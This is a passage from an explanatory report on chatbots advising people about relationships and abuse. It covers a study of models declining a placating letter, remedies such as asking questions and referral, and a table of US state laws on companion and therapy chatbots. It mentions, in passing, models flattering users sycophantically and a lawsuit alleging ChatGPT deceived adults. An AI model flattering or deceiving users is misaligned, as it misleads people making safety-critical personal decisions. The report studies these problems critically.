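The five models held back from such a letter in 56% of replies when the woman added that her boyfriend couldn't eat or sleep, compared with 48% otherwise. Chang and colleagues had expected his distress to have the opposite effect if the models were simply trying to please the user. The models held back in 67% of replies when his excuse was that he wanted to protect her, but in only 45% when he spoke of love or said that a previous girlfriend had cheated on him.

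Declining to write the letter isn't always the safest response. A woman who expects her boyfriend to be violent tonight may want to placate him until she can leave, and a lecture about control won't help her do that. Chang and colleagues argue that an advocate would help her think the request through and leave the decision to her. Their categories allow for this by also counting a reply that postponed the decision or drafted a firmer letter as holding the line. But they examined only the first reply to a scripted request, so we don't know whether any of these models would have gone on to ask if she was afraid.

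### Asking questions and admitting uncertainty

The obvious remedy for a one-sided account is to ask about the other side. According to Dupré, OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that ChatGPT shouldn't answer "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" but should ask questions and weigh pros and cons instead. This is OpenAI's stated goal, and it isn't evidence that ChatGPT does this or that people make better decisions when it does.

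Researchers could test whether asking questions first improves a model's judgment of an absent partner. They could collect separate accounts of the same quarrel from both partners, give the model one account, and have it judge the other partner either immediately or after asking questions. They could then check which judgment was closer to that of people who had read both accounts. In an abusive relationship, asking a woman "How might he see it?" may encourage her to make excuses for him. Asking what happened when she said no would be safer.

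A general statement of uncertainty probably won't be enough, since labels that warn about sycophancy haven't reliably reduced its influence. A specific statement might work better, such as "You haven't told me what you wrote after he said he was working late." Dana would then know what is missing and could supply it, but it's unclear whether she would become less certain about Marek.

### Referral and time limits

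Chatbots already refer people to support services. Prakash and colleagues found that the models often suggested contacting survivors' organisations or getting legal help. That is sensible, but it doesn't tell someone how to deal with a tracker in the meantime, and many of the same answers lacked basic safety warnings. Referral is the main purpose of AinoAid, a chatbot for victims of domestic violence. The review *AI-Enabled First-Response Support After Sexual and Gender-Based Violence* describes it as a gateway to information and services, not a replacement for professionals. Its developers studied survivors' needs and whether people found it usable and acceptable. Those studies can show that people are willing to use the chatbot, but not that it helps more of them reach a refuge or stay safe.

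No study has directly tested limits on session length either. Fang and colleagues' results give some reason to try them, but if people talk for longer because they are lonely, ending the session won't make them less lonely. A limit would also do little to prevent bad advice, since Dana could ask whether she should leave Marek and get an answer in under a minute. A better experiment would randomly assign some people a daily limit and measure whether they used the extra time to contact friends.

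### Laws on companion and therapy chatbots

Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 bills on chatbots introduced in US state legislatures in 2026. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve state laws on companion chatbots that had passed by September. All twelve require providers to disclose that the user is talking to an AI, to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer the person to help.

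| Rule | States | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and crisis referral for companion chatbots | New York, California, Hawaii | In force |
| Similar rules | Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island, Washington | Take effect in 2027 |
| Ban on "unsafe" companion features for under-18s | New York | Takes effect on January 1 |
| Time limits for minors, safety plans and alerts to parents about self-harm | California | Signed in September |

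The last two rows come from newer laws. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general will be able to sue developers who break the ban. Eight states also sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) notes that OpenAI supported the state's limits on chatbots.

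Other laws deal with therapy. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight state laws specifically about mental health chatbots, including Utah's and Delaware's, and say they mainly restrict presenting a chatbot as a licensed professional or a provider of professional care. Under a rule like that, a company can't sell Dana a chatbot as a "couples therapist", but she can still ask an ordinary chatbot whether Marek is a narcissist.

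Another problem is that most of the companion laws apply only to chatbots that seem human and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, with some exceptions for business and other narrow uses. An assistant that someone uses once after a fight may therefore fall under the law in Iowa but not in Oregon.

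The disclosure rules also address the mistake of believing that an AI is a person, which few people in Dana's position make. She knows that she is talking to an AI, and may trust its verdict for that reason. The experiments of Cheng and colleagues suggest that a reminder would do little to reduce its influence on her. The crisis rules are more useful, and some states extend them to severe emotional crises or violence towards others. But they depend on what users reveal about their own condition, and someone who describes a partner's nightly demands for their location may show no sign of a crisis.

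Tobey and colleagues group the laws' requirements under disclosure, protection of minors, crisis response and claims to professional status. None gives rights to a person the user describes, so Marek would still have no way to see or correct the chatbot's conclusions about him.
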